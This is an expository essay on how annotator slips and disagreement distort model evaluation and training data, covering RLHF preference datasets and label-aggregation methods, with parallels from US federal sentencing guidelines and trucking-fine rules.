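
The measured gap between any two models is 70% of the true gap, so a real difference of 5 points appears as 3.5. Detecting this smaller gap with the same confidence takes about twice as many items (1 / 0.7² = 2.04).

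The measured gap between two models shrinks more when raters slip more often on the items where the models differ. Suppose raters slip on 5% of the easy half of a test and 25% of the hard half, which still averages 15%. Both models get every easy item right, but one gets 90% of the hard items right and the other 80%. Their true gap over the whole test is 5 points, but the measured gap is 2.5.

Collecting more labels per item helps if the raters share settled answers. With a 15% slip rate, the majority of three independent labels is wrong 6% of the time, and the measured gap rises to 88% of its true size. With five labels, the measured gap rises to 95% of its true size.

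Mistakes that raters share can put models in the wrong order. If annotators wrongly call every comment in a certain dialect offensive, and such comments make up 10% of the test, a perfect model scores 90%, while an otherwise perfect model that has learned the same prejudice scores 100%. Slips that are equally likely on every item can reverse the order only by chance, but slips concentrated on hard items can do so systematically. With slip rates of 5% on the easy half of the test and 25% on the hard half, a model that is 10 points better than its rival on the hard items and 8 points worse on the easy ones measures about 1 point behind, although it is really 1 point ahead overall.

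No model can predict which labels are slips, so a score well above 85% on labels with a supposed 15% slip rate suggests that the rate is wrong or that some of the mistakes follow a pattern.

### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

Researchers often treat agreement between people as the highest score a model can reach. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and the paper calls this "a practical upper bound" for models trained on the labels.

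A model can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other. Two raters can disagree because either of them slipped, but a model that never slips loses points only when the rater does. If two raters have the same settled answers and each slips 15% of the time, they agree 74.5% of the time. A perfect model would match each of them 85% of the time and the majority of three such raters 94% of the time.

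The same is true when people really hold different views. Suppose a share *p* of people prefer the more popular of two answers. Two people chosen at random agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², while a model that always picks the popular answer agrees with a random person with probability *p*. If *p* is 80%, two people agree 68% of the time and the model matches a person 80% of the time. The two figures are equal only when people are unanimous or evenly split. When there are two options, the best possible model's expected agreement with individual labels is therefore at least as high as the agreement between people.

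This affects what developers conclude from a score. The system for judging research reports was 65.7% accurate, and the paper takes the closeness of that figure to 71.4% as a sign that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs. But if the experts had the same settled preferences and disagreed only by mistake, a perfect model would match a single expert about 83% of the time and the majority of three about 92% of the time, so the system might have a lot of room to improve.

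In two papers, a model agreed with the majority of human raters more than the raters agreed with each other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed with each other 56% of the time, but a language model agreed with their majority 72% of the time. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people scored 168 images. Their average pairwise kappa was 0.53, while an AI judge's kappa with their majority was 0.73, higher than the kappa between any two of them.

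These results don't show that the models judge better than people, because a majority is a steadier target than one person. A fairer test removes one person at a time and compares how well the model and that person agree with everyone else. On this test, the model in *STATe-of-Thoughts* did at least as well as the excluded person in 84% of comparisons. The image judge's scores correlated at 0.70 with the average of all four people, while each person's scores correlated at 0.59 to 0.66 with the average of the other three. This comparison still slightly favors the judge, because an average of four people is steadier than an average of three.

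For numerical ratings, the limit on a model's correlation with the human average is the square root of that average's reliability. The model's scores can't be expected to correlate with the human average more strongly than that average correlates with people's settled scores. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compared a model's estimates of how safe a street looks with people's ratings. A single rating had a reliability of only 0.138, which would cap the model's correlation at 0.37. Averaging the available ratings raised the cap to 0.74. The model's correlation was 0.26, about a third of that cap, so noisy ratings only partly explain why it was low.

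### What errors do to training data

Random slips in human labels mostly reduce the effective size of a training set. If raters slip 15% of the time, true "yes" items still get more "yes" labels than "no" labels, so a model can learn the right answer, but it needs more examples because each label carries less information. When the two answers are about equally common, 1,000 labels with a 15% slip rate carry roughly as much information as 490 clean ones (1,000 × 0.7²).

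Collecting more data doesn't correct errors that follow a pattern. Annotators who label every comment in one dialect offensive might mislabel 10% of all comments, while careless annotators mislabel 15% at random. Yet a model trained on the first group's labels will learn to treat the dialect as offensive, and more examples will strengthen that association. Choosing the dataset with higher agreement would be a mistake here, because the prejudiced annotators could agree 100% of the time and the careless ones only 74.5%.

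Researchers in computational linguistics commonly treated an agreement coefficient of 0.80 as the threshold for usable data. In 2008, Dennis Reidsma and Jean Carletta used simulated labels to show that a model could tolerate much lower agreement if the disagreement looked like random noise, while data above 0.80 could mislead it if the disagreement followed a pattern.

Later work on language models has found patterns of this kind. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* compared people's harm ratings for prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. In 17% of cases, one person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical language. If many annotators react to the wording the same way, a model can learn that technical language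 makes a dangerous request acceptable.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that when its training data mixed pairs with opposite preferences, the models tended to pick up irrelevant cues such as text format. The conflicting preferences about content may have canceled out, leaving superficial habits as the most consistent signal. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from initial experiments, not a controlled test.

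Inconsistent annotators may hold different views from consistent ones, so removing them can shift the overall ratings. In the harm ratings, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts as more harmful than the other half did. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* acknowledges that it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency produces better models.

### Agreement in preference data

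To train a chatbot on human preferences, developers typically show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. A "reward model" learns to predict these choices, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Two people making the same comparison often choose differently. *TaP* (2025) found nearly 80% agreement on 300 randomly selected comparisons, which it contrasts with 60% to 75% elsewhere. The 71.4% agreement about research reports corresponds to a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43. Kappa was higher for reports on law and regulation (0.50) than for those on the arts (0.35).

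Some coefficients are much higher, partly because of how researchers calculate them or select the data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 on 40,476 comparisons, using quadratic weights, which barely penalize small differences. The preference scores have a standard deviation of 1.95, so two annotators could differ by one step on about 84% of comparisons and still reach 0.89, provided they never differed by more. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.70 and dropped 15% of its samples because the annotators couldn't reach a consensus. Dropping such samples makes agreement look higher than it was on the original task.

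How researchers handle ties also matters. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six people compare 120 pairs of answers. It left out one person who agreed less with the others than the others agreed among themselves, and alpha for the remaining five was 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other chose a winner. When both chose a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how large a difference must be to count, which is closer to level noise than to opposite tastes.

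There is less evidence on whether people repeat their own preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. Because slight preferences were unstable, the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on strong ones, which left 291 of the 673 comparisons with a winner. This gives a cleaner test, but the model's 72.8% accuracy doesn't apply to the many everyday choices where one answer is only a little better.

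The 68% can't be combined with the 71.4% for research reports to estimate how often people's settled preferences differ, because the tasks and raters were different. Developers who want that estimate need to measure agreement both within and between people in the same dataset. Many public datasets can't be used to measure even agreement between people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that in some of them, each annotator rated a different set of responses, so no two people judged the same thing.

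### One label or the whole distribution

When several people have labelled an item, the team can take the majority label, ask someone to settle the disagreement, or keep all the votes. The researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed found this the hardest decision at the end of a project. Several believed some of their items were ambiguous, but the next stage of their work required a single label for each.

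Majority voting takes little effort and removes many random slips, but it records a 3–2 vote the same way as a 5–0 vote. If two groups read a text differently, the label also depends on which group supplied more of the raters.

Settling disagreements case by case, known as adjudication, makes most sense when careful checking can find the right answer. For *OSReward* (2026), graduate students judged recordings of AI systems using a computer. Three people labelled each recording independently and wrote down their reasons. Experienced researchers then reviewed the cases where the three disagreed, and could check the written reasons as well as the votes. The labelling, this review and a further check of the hardest cases took about 800 hours.

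An adjudicator who sees the earlier labels may follow the majority. In Pastor and Oostdijk's project, two validators per tweet could choose one of the existing answers or write their own. The validators agreed with the original annotators more often than those annotators agreed with each other, which moved some contested tweets toward the majority reading. Pastor and Oostdijk don't treat this as evidence that the majority was right, and they leave the validators out of their agreement figures.

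Keeping all the votes preserves minority readings and lets developers train a model to predict the share of people who would choose each label. But it also preserves slips. If everyone's settled answer is "yes" and people slip 15% of the time, the votes will split about 85 to 15, and the 15% will look like a real minority view. A team that knows the slip rate can correct the shares the same way it would correct an overall count.

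There is only modest evidence that training on vote shares improves a model's ordinary accuracy. Pastor and Oostdijk compared a model trained on majority labels with one trained on probabilities from the Dawid-Skene model. The second model found 71% of the enthymemes in the test set, compared with 61% for the first, but the test set contained only 51 enthymemes, so the gain was five tweets. The two models also used different training objectives, which could explain part of the difference.

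In October 2026, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, tested three ways of training on the same tweets. One model learned the majority label, another learned the share of votes, and a third predicted how the five votes would be distributed. The third can distinguish a tweet on which it expects people to split from one it knows little about. The table shows macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels), the average distance between the predicted and actual vote shares, and a measure of calibration error, which is low when the predicted probabilities match the votes:

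| Trained on | Macro-F1 | Distance from actual votes | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Vote share | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Distribution of votes | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Most of the majority-trained model's disadvantage in macro-F1 disappeared when the researchers adjusted its cutoff for a positive label, which raised its score to 0.66. Modelling all the votes helps mainly in predicting how people will divide. Macro-F1 also hardly changed when the training set grew from 300 tweets to 1,334. If random slips in the training labels had been the main obstacle, the extra data should have helped. Disagreement in the test labels would hold the score down regardless of the amount of training data.

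Pastor and Oostdijk also propose checking whether a model's errors fall on votes that are unusual for the people who cast them. The check has three steps:

1. For each vote, measure the model's "surprise". If the model gives a tweet a 20% chance of being an enthymeme, its surprise is 0.8 at a "yes" vote and 0.2 at a "no" vote.
2. Measure how unusual the vote is for that annotator, given how the other four voted. One annotator went against four unanimous colleagues 16.5% of the time and another only 1.4% of the time, so the same lone vote is much more unusual coming from the second person.
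3. Calculate the rank correlation between the two measures across all votes.

A high correlation means that the model tends to miss votes that are unusual for the annotator who cast them, which are more likely than other votes to be slips. The correlation was 0.11 for the model trained on majority labels, 0.21 for the one trained on vote shares and 0.24 for the one trained on the distribution.

The idea is useful because it uses information about individual raters that a vote count leaves out. But some of the correlation is automatic. Voting against four colleagues is unusual for everyone, so any model that usually predicts the majority answer will give such a vote a low probability. Calculating the correlation for dissenting votes alone would be a stricter test. The votes are also not fully independent, because for most tweets two of the five came from validators who had seen the original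 answers. Some people may therefore look conformist because of their role. As Pastor and Oostdijk acknowledge, an unusual vote can also be right.

Storing each vote with an anonymous rater identifier lets a project compute a majority label later without losing the individual votes, which can't be recovered from the majority alone. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* tests each AI judge against all 600 individual votes instead of 120 merged labels, so a judge is penalized less for agreeing with a large minority than for choosing an answer nobody supported.

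### Sentencing guidelines

A court has to give each offender one sentence rather than a distribution of sentences, so institutions that want uniform decisions have to change how people decide. The US Congress tried to do this with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. The resulting guidelines, which took effect in November 1987, gave federal judges a table with 258 boxes. Judges used the seriousness of the offense and the offender's criminal record to find the right box, which gave a range of sentences with the top at most 25% above the bottom. They could depart from the range only in limited circumstances.

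Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, tested whether judges' sentences became more alike, using 77,201 real cases from 26 court offices that appeared to assign cases to judges at random. Random assignment gives judges in the same office comparable caseloads, so lasting differences in their average sentences come from the judges. In 1986–87, two typical judges in the same office differed by about 17% of the average sentence, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93, they differed by about 11%, or 3.9 months. The gap shrank proportionally less in months because sentences were getting longer.

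Chance makes judges' averages differ even when the judges are equally severe. In 1986–87, the raw averages implied a typical gap of about 31%, but a simulation with identical judges produced a gap of about 24%. Anderson and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that allows for chance. The variance calculations in the 1981 survey also allowed for it. If an organization ranks its employees by their raw averages, some will look harsh and others lenient even if all are equally severe.

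The 17% is much smaller than the level noise in the 1981 survey, where a standard deviation of 2.5 years implies a typical gap of about 2.8 years between two judges, or 40% of the average sentence. The survey compared judges across the country, including regions with different habits, while Anderson and colleagues compared judges in the same office. Real cases also involve lawyers, plea bargains and probation reports, which may narrow the differences before a judge decides.

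The guidelines probably account for only part of the improvement. The estimated gap fell from about 21% in 1984–85 to 17% in 1986–87, before the guidelines took effect. Congress also began introducing mandatory minimum sentences in the mid-1980s, which restrict judges in a similar way.

Anderson and colleagues measured differences in judges' average severity, which provide little information about stable pattern noise. If one judge is hard on fraud and lenient on drugs, and another is the reverse, their averages can be identical while defendants' sentences still depend on who hears the case. Anderson and colleagues also didn't measure the effect of parole before the guidelines, when the time a prisoner served could differ from the sentence the judge announced. They didn't measure differences between prosecutors either. One prosecutor might choose a charge with a ten-year minimum where another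 would choose one that leads to five years, and a strict sentencing table makes that choice more important.

The table may also give the same sentence to two offenders who deserve different ones, and Anderson and colleagues caution that some of the new uniformity may have been unwarranted. They say a 1991 study by the commission that wrote the guidelines missed this possibility. The study grouped cases by the factors relevant under the guidelines and counted departures from the guidelines as disparity, so it could only confirm that judges were following them. Many judges thought the rules suppressed something valuable, and 73% of judges surveyed in 1996 said mandatory guidelines were unnecessary.

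The Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005. *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, a report by TRAC, a research center at Syracuse University, compared 873 judges who sentenced 301,326 defendants from 2016 to 2020. For each courthouse, it calculated the difference between the highest and lowest of the judges' median sentences. Half of the 159 courthouses had a difference of 16 months or more. Seven had none, and in Philadelphia the medians ranged from zero to 64 months.

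These figures don't show that disparity grew after 2005. They compare the two most extreme judges in each courthouse, not two typical ones, and that difference tends to be larger where there are more judges. TRAC found much the same overall results in a study almost a decade earlier, and it stresses that differences between judges aren't necessarily unwarranted.

### A shared rule for fines

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the trucking safety agency described earlier, let its investigators build the shared rule that its software uses to calculate fines. A noise audit alone would have shown only how much the investigators disagreed. The organizers also fitted an equation to each investigator's fines, which showed how much weight that investigator gave to each factor. The investigators hadn't known that their weights differed.

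According to Doherty and colleagues, seeing these weights let them discuss their criteria instead of arguing over individual fines. The first model covered safety violations, and later meetings produced models for other types, including hazardous materials and record keeping violations.

Asking the investigators how they weighed the factors would probably have worked less well. Doherty and colleagues describe a study in which 42 professors set salaries for fictional colleagues, and 40 of them also stated how much each factor mattered. For all 40, the weights inferred from their decisions predicted their other decisions better than the weights they had stated. In another study, negotiators who re-enacted a bitter strike at the Dow Chemical Company were confident that they understood their opponents' priorities, but they misjudged them.

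An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to settle in advance whether stable differences are noise or policy. Investigators can argue for a weight that others have overlooked, and the group can adopt it. But discussion can also favor the most senior or persuasive person, and the finished formula will leave out any circumstance the group didn't think to include, such as a company having reported its own violation.

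The evidence that the fines became more consistent is weaker than the evidence on sentencing, because Doherty and colleagues give no before-and-after figures. The software always produces the same fine from the same inputs, but if investigators still have to judge how culpable a company was, two of them may enter different answers. The agency could measure the remaining inconsistency by giving several investigators the same file and comparing their inputs and the resulting fines.
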